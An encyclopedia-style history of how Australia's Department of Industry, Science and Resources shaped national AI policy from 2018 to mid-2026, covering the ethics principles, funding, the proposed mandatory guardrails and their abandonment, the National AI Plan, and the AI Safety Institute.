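# Australia's industry department and national AI policy, 2018 to 2026

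## How AI became the industry department's business, 2018 to 2022

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) is the Australian federal department for industry policy, science and mining. Between 2018 and mid-2026, DISR and its predecessors wrote most of the national government's artificial intelligence (AI) policy. They published a set of ethics principles in 2019, proposed binding rules for high-risk AI in 2024 and produced a National AI Plan in 2025. DISR also set up the AI Safety Institute, a unit that assesses advanced AI models. DISR no longer leads AI policy alone, because in July 2026 the government made a new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department responsible for coordinating it.

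The industry department became responsible for AI gradually, without any single decision. It already looked after innovation and the national science agency, so it received most of the AI money in the 2018 budget and took on the work that came with it. Until July 2022, though, the Prime Minister's department ran the government's broader digital strategy. It was also responsible for the question of whether AI needed new laws, which later became much more important.

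### How the government divides subjects

An Australian minister is a member of parliament who heads or shares a portfolio, meaning a department (sometimes two) and related agencies. In 2018, Senator Michaelia Cash held the Jobs and Innovation portfolio. According to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2018-19* (2018), three colleagues helped her run it. The industry side of the portfolio included the department and seven other bodies, including the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), the national science agency.

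The prime minister decides which department gets which subject, and the Governor-General signs the decision into effect in an Administrative Arrangements Order. These Orders "formally allocate executive responsibility among ministers", in the wording of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2019), a public summary of one of them. (That department, PM&C for short, advises the prime minister and coordinates policy across the rest of the government.)

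The Australian Government's *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2019), which took effect on 1 February 2020, lists the matters each department deals with and the Acts of Parliament its minister administers. The industry department had only a weak claim to AI under the Order. Its matters included science policy, "technology diffusion" and "National policy issues relating to the digital economy", but not AI by name. The Acts its minister administered covered patents, trade marks, weights and measures, offshore petroleum and CSIRO.

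Other ministers were responsible for most of the laws that a harmful AI system might break. The Attorney-General administered the Privacy Act and the Acts against race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The Treasurer was responsible for competition and consumer policy and for most of the Competition and Consumer Act, while the industry minister kept only the part on country-of-origin claims. The department that handled communications was also responsible for copyright and online safety.

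A "lead agency" is the department that drafts policy on a subject and coordinates the other departments. It can commission research, run consultations, give out grants and prepare proposals for cabinet. It cannot fine a company for misusing personal data, and it cannot rewrite the Privacy Act without the Attorney-General and Parliament. Between 2018 and 2022 the industry department's AI work consisted of papers, principles and grants, which was roughly what it could produce without legislation from another minister.

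The department also changed its name twice between 2018 and 2022. It began in September 2015 as the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science (DIIS). The Australian Government's *Abolition and renaming of Departments of State* (2019) records that in December 2019 the government abolished four other bodies and renamed this one the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources (DISER), effective 1 February 2020. DISER was the same organisation as DIIS with energy and small business added, which is why some accounts date it to 2015 and others to 2020. It became DISR on 1 July 2022, when the Australian Government's *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2022) took effect and energy moved to a different department.

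Five ministers held the posts that mattered for AI in this period.

| Minister | Title | In office | Department's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelia Cash | Jobs and Innovation | December 2017 to August 2018 | DIIS |
| Karen Andrews | Industry, Science and Technology | August 2018 to March 2021 | DIIS, then DISER |
| Christian Porter | Industry, Science and Technology | March to September 2021 | DISER |
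| Angus Taylor | Industry, Energy and Emissions Reduction | October 2021 to May 2022 | DISER |
| Melissa Price | Science and Technology | October 2021 to May 2022 | DISER |

### The 2018 budget and the ethics principles

The department's AI work starts, for practical purposes, with the budget of May 2018. Scott Morrison, who was then Treasurer and became prime minister that August, set aside $29.9 million over four years for AI and machine learning. Information Age's *Budget 2018 AI boost with an ethical focus* (2018) gives the split: $26 million for DIIS, $2.3 million for CSIRO and $1.5 million for the Department of Education and Training. (The parts fall $0.1 million short of the total because of rounding.)

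Much of the measure had little to do with regulation. It funded PhD scholarships, school materials, and AI projects in the Cooperative Research Centres, a grant program that pairs companies with researchers. The government hoped to help businesses in digital health, farming, energy, mining and cybersecurity, as Computerworld (2018) reported from the budget documents. The measure also covered policy work on a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national AI ethics framework, according to the budget text quoted in ICT Career's *Budget brings STEM boost*.

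The program was small. DIIS's share came to about $6.5 million a year, while the department expected total resources of $2.3 billion in 2018–19. The same budget gave the new Australian Space Agency $26 million over four years, almost exactly what DIIS got for AI. Cash's part in AI policy was limited to this measure and the digital strategy that DIIS was then drafting for the whole government. She left the portfolio in August 2018, when Morrison replaced Malcolm Turnbull as prime minister.

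Karen Andrews took over and published the digital strategy, *Australia's Tech Future*, at the end of that year. It replaced one that the communications department had first issued in 2011, according to iTnews' *Australia finally gets a new digital economy strategy*. The industry department had taken on the digital economy fairly recently. The Order of September 2013, reprinted by the Canberra news site The RiotACT, has the same line about "national policy issues relating to the digital economy" under Communications.

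Most of the policy work on AI that the 2018 budget had paid for came out in 2019, and CSIRO did a good deal of the writing. In April its data and digital arm, Data61, published a discussion paper on AI ethics for the department, with eight draft principles. The department took comments, revised the list, and in November Andrews released the final AI Ethics Principles. There were again eight:

- AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
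- They should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- They should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- They should uphold privacy and keep data secure.
- They should work reliably and do what their makers intend them to do.
- People should be able to find out when an AI system is dealing with them, or significantly affecting them.
- Anyone whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
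- The people responsible for a system should be identifiable and accountable for its outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The principles were voluntary. A company could adopt all eight, some or none, and no regulator was responsible for checking. If a lender's software rejected a loan application, for example, the applicant should have been able to contest the result under the seventh principle. But if the lender provided no way to do so, the applicant could not enforce the principle in court. They would need to show that the lender had broken an existing law, such as the Sex Discrimination Act, which applied whether or not the lender knew about the principles. The April draft had included a principle about complying with the law, but the department dropped it from the final list. This made little difference because everyone already had to obey the law.

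There is a fair case for starting with a voluntary list. In 2019 few governments had any AI-specific law to copy, and the department could issue a list quickly and on its own authority. The list also gave companies and other departments a shared vocabulary. But the firms most likely to follow a voluntary code are the careful ones, which are not the main worry.

The technology roadmap, *Artificial Intelligence: Solving problems, growing the economy and improving our quality of life*, came out the same month as the final principles. In it, Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues (2019) treat AI mainly as an economic opportunity. They suggest Australia could specialise in natural resources and the environment, health and ageing, and cities and infrastructure. Standards Australia, the national standards body, handled the standards work and published its own roadmap in March 2020.

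### The AI Action Plan and the National AI Centre

In late 2020 the department began work on a larger project, a national AI action plan. Its discussion paper, *An AI Action Plan for all Australians*, invited the public to help shape a national vision for AI and presented the technology as part of the recovery from the pandemic. Andrews moved to another portfolio in March 2021, before the plan was ready, and Christian Porter inherited it.

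Porter was minister for less than six months. In that time, the May 2021 budget funded the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), and Porter released the plan in June. It had four aims: to get businesses to develop and adopt AI, to train and attract specialists, to use AI on national problems, and to make Australia a leader in "responsible and inclusive" AI.

Porter put the plan's total at $124.1 million in the Australian Government's *Action plan positions Australia to be a global leader in artificial intelligence* (2021), while LabOnline's *Budget 2021–2022* (2021) gives $117.8 million over four years. The totals probably differ because some of the programs ran for five or six years. Either total is about four times what the government had promised in 2018.

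The largest item was $53.8 million over four years for a National AI Centre (NAIC) and four "AI and Digital Capability Centres", according to Public Spectrum, a news site for public servants. Another $33.7 million was for businesses to pilot AI solutions to national problems, $24.7 million was for a graduate training program and $12 million was for regional grants. Nearly all of this money was to help people build or use AI. To promote responsible AI, the plan relied on the voluntary principles of 2019 and added no new duties.

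Porter resigned from the ministry in September 2021, and the industry job split in two. Angus Taylor took the senior post, which combined industry with energy and emissions. Melissa Price became Minister for Science and Technology and made the AI announcements, so Taylor, though nominally the industry minister, hardly figures in the history of AI policy. (Morrison had also secretly held the industry portfolio himself since April 2021, which the public learned only in August 2022. His one known use of it concerned an offshore gas permit.)

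Price launched the NAIC on 14 December 2021, a date given in a post by Price that SmartCompany reproduced. The centre's task was to help businesses use AI "by coordinating Australia's AI expertise and capabilities", according to the Australian Government's *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*. It had no power over anyone and began inside Data61 rather than the department.

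The government probably put the centre in Data61 for practical reasons. The centre was meant to connect businesses with AI experts, so it needed experts nearby, and Data61 employed them. Data61 had also written the ethics discussion paper and the roadmap, so the department already knew its work. And because CSIRO already belonged to the industry portfolio, the government could open the centre without creating a new agency. But this meant that the people who dealt with businesses every day worked in a different organisation from the people who wrote the policy. The government later moved the NAIC into the department.

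In 2022 Price announced $44 million for the four capability centres, which industry would run. This was almost a year after the government first promised them, according to iTnews' *Four industry-run AI centres to share in $44m*. If the $44 million came out of the original $53.8 million, as the plan's breakdown implies, the NAIC itself had a little under $10 million for four years. That is a small budget for a national body, and it fits a centre whose work was making introductions and giving advice.

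### The Prime Minister's department and the question of regulation

PM&C ran the larger program that included the AI Action Plan. Judging by AI funding alone, though, the industry department had the lead by the end of 2021.

Morrison had set up a Digital Technology Taskforce in November 2019, according to *Digital Australia Strategy*, a submission from the telecommunications consumer group ACCAN. Its purpose was to make Australia a leading digital economy by 2030. The taskforce sat in PM&C because too many departments were working on the same thing, and Bushell-Embling (2019), in *Govt establishes Digital Technology Taskforce*, reported that it would promote a coordinated response across agencies. InnovationAus lists Treasury, Attorney-General's, Home Affairs, Education, the communications department and DISER among the departments that contributed staff. DISER, the industry department, was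 therefore involved in the taskforce but did not lead it.

PM&C also gained formal responsibility for policy on the government's own information technology, which Morrison moved there from the Department of Social Services in April 2021. The same amendment, the Australian Government's *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2021), moved small business policy from DISER to Treasury.

The taskforce's main product was the *Digital Economy Strategy 2030*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Morrison announced it on 6 May 2021 with almost $1.2 billion in funding, according to Liberal Party NSW's *A modern digital economy to secure Australia's future* (2021). The AI Action Plan's $124.1 million was roughly a tenth of that. When Porter released the plan, he said it "forms part of our Digital Economy Strategy", according to GovTech Review's *Government releases AI Action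 Plan*. PM&C also published the strategy's progress report, *Digital Economy Strategy 2022 Update* (2022).

The minister for the digital economy was by then Jane Hume, who also held superannuation and financial services and worked from the Treasury portfolio. In March 2022 she opened a consultation on how the law should treat AI and automated decision-making, meaning decisions that software makes or helps to make. PM&C had written the consultation paper, although DISER held most of the program money for AI and the Action Plan might have made an industry minister seem the natural person to launch it.

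The paper was the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022). According to the law firm Allens' summary, *Government opens consultation on ADM and AI regulatory frameworks* (2022), it contained ten questions for industry and the public, and the government expected to publish a second paper on possible reforms later that year. The Digital Technology Taskforce also planned to use the answers in a "Digital Age Policy Framework", a set of general principles for future digital regulation.

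None of this was a proposal to restrict AI. In the Australian Government's *Have your say on Australia's digital economy regulation settings* (2022), Hume worried that "outdated regulations" might make Australia miss out on the benefits, which she put at more than $20 trillion for the world economy by 2030. Price had used the same figure when launching the NAIC. Both ministers argued for better rules largely on the grounds that people and companies would then use more AI. But in the consultation PM&C asked whether the law needed to change, a question the industry department's own work had not addressed. The ethics principles were about what organisations should choose to do.

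The Morrison Government lost office before it could respond to the consultation. The taskforce had first asked for submissions by 22 April 2022, then extended the deadline to 20 May, the day before Labor won the federal election. On 1 July, PM&C's digital economy work moved to the industry department, by then called DISR, along with the unanswered questions about AI law.

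## Ed Husic and the proposal for binding rules, 2022 to 2025

After Labor won the May 2022 election, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made Ed Husic Minister for Industry and Science, a job he held from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025. In that time DISR went from publishing voluntary principles to designing binding duties for companies, but the government did not introduce a bill to make them law.

### What moved in July 2022

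Albanese announced the new arrangement of departments hours after his first ministers were sworn in. iTnews' *DTA to move from PM&C to Finance* describes how he split up PM&C's digital work. The Department of Finance got policy on the government's own technology, along with the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises on it. DISR got policy on the digital economy.

The Administrative Arrangements Order doesn't name AI in either of its June versions. The version of 1 June gave DISR "national policy issues relating to the digital economy", the same words that the industry department already had in the 2019 Order. The later version, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2022) dated 23 June, replaced these with "economy-wide" digital policy and coordination, along with technology policy and critical technology policy. The wording can't have settled who led on AI, because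 PM&C had run the Digital Economy Strategy while the industry department had much the same words in its list of responsibilities.

The staff did change departments. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Annual report 2022–23* (2023) lists three units that came from PM&C: the Digital Technology Taskforce, the Critical Technologies Policy Coordination Office and the Office of Supply Chain Resilience. They were small, with combined expenses of about $8.5 million for the year, and the accounts date their transfer to 3 August. (The energy and climate work that DISR gave up in the same reshuffle took about $20 billion of assets with it.) But the Digital Technology Taskforce had run PM&C's 2022 consultation on AI law, so its move brought the AI programs and the question of regulation into one department.

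The transfer is therefore the best explanation of how the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) became the lead agency, even though the Order did not give it that title. In *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), a submission to a review of the online safety law, DISR said it was "leading coordination of the whole-of-government effort" on safe and responsible AI. It also said that each portfolio remained responsible for its own legislation, so the old limits on a lead agency still applied.

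### The 2023 consultation

The department spent much of Husic's first year setting up the $15 billion National Reconstruction Fund, which invests in manufacturing, and preparing a quantum technology strategy. AI was a smaller part of its work. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people began using AI that could write. DISR and the Digital Transformation Agency issued interim guidance on such tools to government agencies, and DISR returned to the question of regulation it had inherited from PM&C.

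The department published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, on 1 June 2023. The paper contained 20 questions and was meant to "identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape", according to a passage quoted in *Mind the Gap*, by the law firm Cornwalls. A report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the government on science, was released at the same time. In *Safe and responsible AI*, the announcement of both papers, Husic said the benefits of AI were "massive" but that safeguards were needed. He also credited Australia's early adoption of AI ethics principles to Labor's advocacy, although a Coalition minister had released the principles.

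The options ran from voluntary codes to regulation. In *An AI balancing act*, a guide from the law firm MinterEllison, Mellis and Thomas (2023) also note a possible framework for managing risk. DISR's draft sorted uses of AI into low, medium and high risk, with obligations that increased with the risk. For example, a spam filter would be low risk and a surgical robot high risk.

DISR extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August, received more than 500 submissions and published 448 of them, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023). One submission came from Reset Tech Australia, a group that campaigns on digital harms. Its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* opposed both voluntary codes and co-regulation, in which industry writes rules that a regulator then enforces.

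The Gradient Institute, a research organisation that works on responsible AI, objected to the framework itself, arguing that the risk levels would not match controls to the particular risks of each use. A hiring tool and a self-driving car might both be high risk, but the hiring tool needs checks for discrimination and the car needs crash testing. The institute also pointed out that DISR had not addressed the dangers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which might threaten public safety whatever their intended use.

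DISR interpreted the responses as showing that stakeholders overwhelmingly thought voluntary compliance was no longer enough for high-risk AI. HSF Kramer described a wide range of views. The two accounts are compatible, because respondents could agree that some uses needed binding rules and still disagree about which uses, what rules and who should enforce them.

The government gave a partial answer in January 2024, in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It committed to considering mandatory "guardrails", meaning legal duties for those who develop or use AI in high-risk settings. Low-risk uses would continue largely as before. The government could immediately start developing a voluntary safety standard, working with industry on labelling AI-generated material, and setting up an expert group to advise on the guardrails.

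The temporary AI Expert Group followed in February, with 12 members from industry, universities and the law. DISR asked it to work out how to define high risk, which duties to impose, and what kind of law to put them in. It was to concentrate on testing, transparency and accountability. The group could advise the government but not make rules, and it had only a few months before DISR consulted the public again.

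The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) also helped set the rules for AI inside government. According to its *Annual report 2023–24* (2024), it co-led an AI in Government Taskforce, which a committee of department heads had set up in July 2023. The taskforce wrote guidance, policies and standards for public servants. Setting these rules was easier than regulating companies because the government could instruct its own agencies without passing a law.

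### How the guardrails would have worked

On 5 September 2024 Husic released the proposals that the Expert Group had advised on. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' paper on mandatory guardrails, concluded from the department's consultations that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Most existing laws punish or compensate for harm after it happens. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system may not know that software was involved, so they may never complain, and the system can reject thousands of others in the meantime. The guardrails were meant to make organisations find and fix such problems before they caused harm.

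The duties would have applied to two groups of systems. The first was AI whose known or foreseeable uses were high risk. DISR proposed deciding this by a set of principles, which covered harm to:

- people's human rights
- their physical or mental health and safety
- their legal position, or other interests of similar importance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
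- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

An organisation would also have had to consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. A chatbot answering questions about parcel deliveries would probably not have met the test, while one giving medical advice could have, even if both ran on the same model.

This test was flexible but somewhat vague. DISR asked whether it should instead list high-risk uses, as the European Union does in its AI Act. A company can check a list quickly, but the government has to keep updating it as new uses appear. Principles cover new uses automatically, though a small business might need a lawyer to tell it whether its software counts.

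The second group was general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers can't foresee every use, so a test based on use does not work well. DISR proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, and asked whether a narrower threshold, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, would be better. The proposal partly addressed the Gradient Institute's complaint about frontier models, although most of the companies that build them are overseas and would have been harder for an Australian regulator to supervise.

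Each organisation covered by the rules would have had ten duties, with the details depending on whether it developed the AI or deployed it (that is, used it to provide a product or service):

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, with someone in charge and a plan for complying with the law.
2. Identify risks and reduce them.
3. Protect the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data.
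4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure that humans can control the system or step in.
6. Tell people when AI makes a decision about them, interacts with them or generates content.
7. Give the people whom a system affects a way to challenge its use or its results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance.
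10. Carry out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the organisation has met the other duties.

If a bank used software bought from a supplier to decide on loans, the fourth duty would have required both companies to test whether the software wrongly rejected certain groups of applicants, and to keep checking once it was in use. The sixth would have required the bank to tell applicants that AI was involved. The seventh would have let applicants challenge a rejection and, unlike the similar ethics principle of 2019, would have been binding.

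The eighth duty matters because the bank may not know how the software works, and it can't judge whether the training data suited Australian customers unless the supplier describes the data. For the tenth, DISR considered assessment by the developers themselves, by independent assessors or by a regulator. Self-assessment is cheapest, but a company that missed a problem in testing may well miss it again when assessing itself.

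### The voluntary version

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) released the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) on the same day as the proposals, although its cover is dated August 2024. The NAIC had developed the standard, starting with a meeting of AI specialists in February and discussions with industry in March.

The voluntary standard also has ten guardrails. The first nine closely match the proposed legal duties, but under the tenth, organisations should consult the people their AI affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. DISR left conformity assessment out of the voluntary list but recommended record-keeping and testing that would prepare organisations for it. The first version was mainly for deployers, because most Australian businesses that work with AI use other companies' systems. DISR planned more technical guidance for developers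 in the next version.

DISR wrote that the Standard "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like". A company that followed it would already have done most of the work of complying when the law arrived. This gave companies a better reason to follow the Standard than they had for following the ethics principles, but only if they believed a law was coming.

### Three kinds of law

DISR had not chosen a legal route for the guardrails. It asked for views on three.

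| Route | What Parliament would do | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend existing laws | Add the guardrails separately to laws on subjects such as privacy, consumer protection and medical devices | Businesses deal with regulators they already know | Rules may differ between sectors and leave gaps |
| Framework law | Define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend other laws so that existing regulators can enforce them | The definitions are the same everywhere | The guardrails reach only as far as the other laws do |
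| AI Act | Create a single law for the whole economy, with its own enforcement | Covers uses that no existing law reaches | May duplicate existing rules, and may need a new regulator |

Business groups mostly wanted the government to rely on existing laws and regulators as far as possible. A company that makes AI software for diagnosing disease, for instance, already deals with the medicines regulator, and a separate AI Act could make the company prove the same things twice. Another worry was that overseas developers would delay products in Australia, a fairly small market, if its rules were unusual. DISR tried to limit this risk by drawing its guardrails from overseas approaches.

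The case for a single Act was strongest for general-purpose models, because no sector's regulator is an obvious fit for a model that people use for homework, legal advice and computer code. With a single Act, the government would also avoid amending many laws one at a time, each with its own minister. The compromise, a framework law, would still have required many of those amendments.

### The budgets and the National AI Centre

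Husic's first large AI measure came in the May 2023 budget. He said it provided $41 million for the NAIC and a new program to help small and medium businesses adopt AI responsibly. iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* gives $101.2 million for responsible AI, but this total appears to include quantum technology. DISR's annual report for that year lists $19.8 million for a quantum centre and $40.2 million for a program of technology challenges. Subtracting these leaves $41.2 million for AI, which fits Husic's figure.

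The May 2024 budget provided $39.9 million over five years from 2023–24, with more of it for policy than before. DISR got $15.7 million over two years to analyse and coordinate AI policy across government, including reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law. A further $2.6 million was to address national security risks from AI.

The largest part, $21.6 million, was to "establish and reshape" the NAIC and an AI advisory body, according to budget wording quoted in Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The government planned the advisory body as a permanent successor to the Expert Group but later dropped it. DISR said the government was "repurposing" the $21.6 million, which means it had already set the money aside for something else. If the whole amount was repurposed, no more than $18.3 million of the package was new.

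The two measures add up to $81.1 million, about two-thirds of what Christian Porter's AI Action Plan had promised in 2021. Writing rules costs much less than running grant programs, so the smaller sum does not show that Husic cared less about AI. But DISR was designing a regulatory scheme for the whole economy on a modest budget, and neither measure paid for a regulator to enforce it.

The NAIC moved from CSIRO to DISR in July 2024. Two months later, DISR published the Standard that the centre had developed. The move ended the centre's separation from the policy staff. It also created a possible conflict, because the centre's role was to encourage companies to use AI while its department proposed new duties for them.

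### No bill by May 2025

The consultation on the guardrails closed on 4 October 2024. When Albanese called an election in March 2025, the government hadn't introduced a bill or announced which of the three legal routes it preferred.

When he released the proposals, Husic's explanation was that the subject was "one of the most complex policy challenges" facing governments anywhere, according to Information Age's *Australian govt proposes EU-style AI regulations*. That is a reasonable point, but the government had also chosen a slow process. The guardrails paper came 15 months after the discussion paper, with an interim response and an expert group in between, and PM&C had already asked the public about AI law in 2022. By the time DISR had a detailed proposal, an election was at most eight months away.

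DISR's officials said in their June 2024 submission that it was also difficult to fit the guardrails together with changes to privacy and online safety law that other departments were handling. The reviews of health care, consumer and copyright law had funding until mid-2026. The government would have had to either wait for the results and legislate after the election, or legislate sooner and risk writing rules that overlapped with the reviews.

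Critics in 2023 had also disagreed about the design, and the proposals settled only part of that argument. The proposals now covered general-purpose models but still imposed the same ten duties on every high-risk system, which was close to what the Gradient Institute had objected to. Reset Tech had warned against relying on voluntary measures, and by the election the voluntary Standard was the only version of the guardrails in operation.

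Labor won the election on 3 May 2025 with a larger majority, but Husic lost his place in the ministry within days. Labor's factions divide ministerial posts among themselves, and his faction, the New South Wales Right, had to give one up. No public evidence links his removal to AI.

Tim Ayres took over on 13 May. That afternoon the government issued a new Administrative Arrangements Order that changed the department's technology responsibilities, as InnovationAus' *Industry department given new 'sovereign capability' orders* reported. The responsibilities now included the "safe and responsible use" of technology, a phrase DISR had used for its AI work since 2023.

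## Tim Ayres, the National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute, 2025 to mid-2026

Ayres became Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, and Andrew Charlton joined him as Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy. By the end of 2025 the government had dropped Husic's mandatory guardrails and chosen to rely on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise the regulators who enforce them.

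### What the new ministers wanted

In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, in September 2024, Husic had said the government was "determined" to put safety measures in place. Ayres talked more about industry. He had spent 25 years as an official of the manufacturing workers' union, where he saw factories close and their skills and technology disappear. In *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*, he said he approached AI the same way as other industrial challenges. He wanted Australia to attract data centres and develop its own AI businesses to make it more resilient and independent. He said closing the door on AI would be "an act of intergenerational robbery".

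Ayres and Husic differed partly in emphasis. Husic had also wanted an AI industry, and in December 2024 he announced a National AI Capability Plan to guide investment in it, as a separate project from the guardrails. In his October 2025 *Speech to the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's Business Leaders' Summit*, Ayres promised a "broader, more expansive" plan that would deal with industry, workers and safety together.

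Ayres also gave unions a larger role. He thought employers and workers should decide in each workplace how to use AI, without "new national bureaucracies that duplicate what we already have". The *Australian Financial Review* ran an opinion piece headed "Tim Ayres is wrong" when he first argued for union involvement, a few weeks into the job.

He promised that everyone would share in the benefits of AI, "not just AI firms or big corporate players". In a submission that September, the Human Technology Institute (HTI), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, quoted this promise and argued that the government could keep it only with a "proactive regulatory response" (HTI, 2025). By then, ministers were moving away from such a response.

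### From a pause to a reversal

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on making the guardrails mandatory until the government had finished reviewing the gaps in existing law. The commission's interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, proposed making rules specifically for AI only where existing regulation could not be adapted and a technology-neutral rule was not feasible. A technology-neutral rule applies whatever tool causes the harm.

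The commissioners' main worry was that badly designed rules would slow the use of AI. They thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over ten years, but the studies they drew on put the gain in multifactor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) anywhere from 0.5% to 13%. This wide range makes it hard to compare the benefits at stake with the harm that the guardrails might have prevented.

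According to InnovationAus' *News Wrap*, Treasurer Jim Chalmers also said the government would review regulation for gaps before it considered a separate AI Act, although DISR had already spent two years on similar analysis under Husic. Later that month Startup Daily (2025) reported that the government was moving to abandon an AI Act and that Labor MPs were split over it.

In October the NAIC published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed earlier advice, including the ten practices of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, into six practices. Ayres listed them in his speech the following week: accountability, planning, measuring and managing risks, disclosure, testing, and human oversight. Data quality, record-keeping and people's ability to challenge a decision no longer had separate practices.

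A shorter list makes sense for a farm or a café that uses someone else's AI tool, but following it could not give companies the head start on future legislation that was promised with the Standard. About six weeks after the new guidance came out, the government confirmed that it would not legislate the guardrails.

This went further than the commissioners' August advice, which was to pause until the government had completed its reviews. Treasury had found in October that consumer law could broadly cope with AI, but the Attorney-General was still rewriting the Privacy Act and consulting on copyright. The Productivity Commission's (2025) final report, published later in December, called the guardrails the government's "previous proposal". It advised using such rules only as a last resort and still urged ministers to complete, publish and act on the reviews as soon as possible.

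### The National AI Plan

Ayres and Charlton released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Its goals were to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Ayres said the government was investing more than $460 million in AI-related training, support and advice, but most of this seems to have been money from earlier programs. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) to a Senate inquiry lists $426 million in what it describes as existing support, made up of $362 million in research grants, $47 million for graduate training and $17 million for centres that help small businesses adopt AI.

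One new promise was an "AI Accelerator", a round of grants for businesses and researchers who develop AI together. The government planned to run it through the Cooperative Research Centres program, which it had used for AI projects in 2018.

The Plan kept existing laws as the foundation for regulating AI. *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' chapter on the subject, leaves each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. An employer who used AI to screen job applicants, for example, had no new duty to test the system for bias first. The government also promised it would "not hesitate to intervene" if the country needed more regulation.

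Ayres gave several reasons for not having a single AI Act. AI was advancing by the day, so a "set and forget" law might not keep people safe. Privacy, consumer and workplace safety laws already applied to AI, and a catch-all law could duplicate them and make it less clear which regulator was accountable. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Charlton, speaking beside Ayres, had said that any rules made then would "unquestionably be out of date" within six or twelve months.

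The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds, because a duty to test a system before release and monitor it afterwards does not depend on how the system works. Much of the guardrails proposal consisted of such duties. Old laws also go out of date. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, told ABC News (2026) that Australia's privacy law was "dangerously out of date" because lawmakers had largely drafted it before the internet. He said updating it was probably the biggest single step the government could take to protect people's personal information from misuse.

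Duplication, which business groups had raised in 2024, is the better reason for abandoning the guardrails, but it doesn't apply to general-purpose models, which no existing regulator clearly covers. DISR itself had found the existing system inadequate. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, complained that the government had abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice.

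Other critics disagreed about what was wrong with the Plan. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision on guardrails "a major reversal". In its *Media Release* (2025), Digital Rights Watch welcomed the support for regulators, privacy reform and workers, but objected that these were aspirations without firm commitments, and called for separate AI legislation. In *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions*, the Coalition's O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) described the Plan as incoherent and "written by unions, for unions".

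Husic kept calling for an AI Act from the backbench. In June 2026 he told ABC News that the government had "blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He said that Australia's social media laws had already angered Trump and Elon Musk, and that ministers did not want another fight. Ayres replied that the decision had nothing to do with the Trump administration. He pointed out that the government had been willing to regulate large technology companies when it restricted social media for under-16s.

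The evidence does not settle this. Husic had left the ministry more than six months before the Plan came out, so his account of the final decision is probably not first-hand. The government had a plausible motive, because in October 2025 it signed a critical minerals agreement with Trump and agreed to negotiate a technology deal that would cover AI. But it also had the Productivity Commission's advice, and a minister more interested in building an AI industry than in regulating one.

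### The advisory body

The government also dropped the permanent advisory body it had funded in 2024, which would have brought in people from industry, universities and civil society. ABC News reported that officials had spent 15 months and almost $200,000 narrowing 270 experts down to 12 nominees.

The news came out in December 2025 through DISR's answer to Senator Jane Hume, who as a minister had opened the 2022 consultation on AI law. The department said that the appointments "will not proceed" and that it would use "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations", as well as the AI Safety Institute. Startup Daily quoted a spokesperson for Ayres as saying the proposal had been "superseded by a more dynamic and responsible approach".

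This has some merit, because an institute with technical staff can test an AI model and a committee of 12 outsiders mostly can't. But the two would have done different jobs, since the Institute's staff are public servants who work for the minister, while the advisers would have had careers elsewhere and more freedom to disagree. The Coalition's Alex Hawke called the decision "a kick in the teeth" for business. Independent senator David Pocock, who had accused the government of repeating "industry lines", wanted ministers to listen more to independent researchers.

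### The AI Safety Institute

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia agreed to create an AI safety institute. Eighteen months later, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton announced that it would open early in 2026. Under the Plan, the Institute works on "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developers built it. An example is a model that could help someone design a weapon. The Institute also works on "downstream" harms to the people a model affects. If a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, for example, the Institute would share what it knew with the health regulators.

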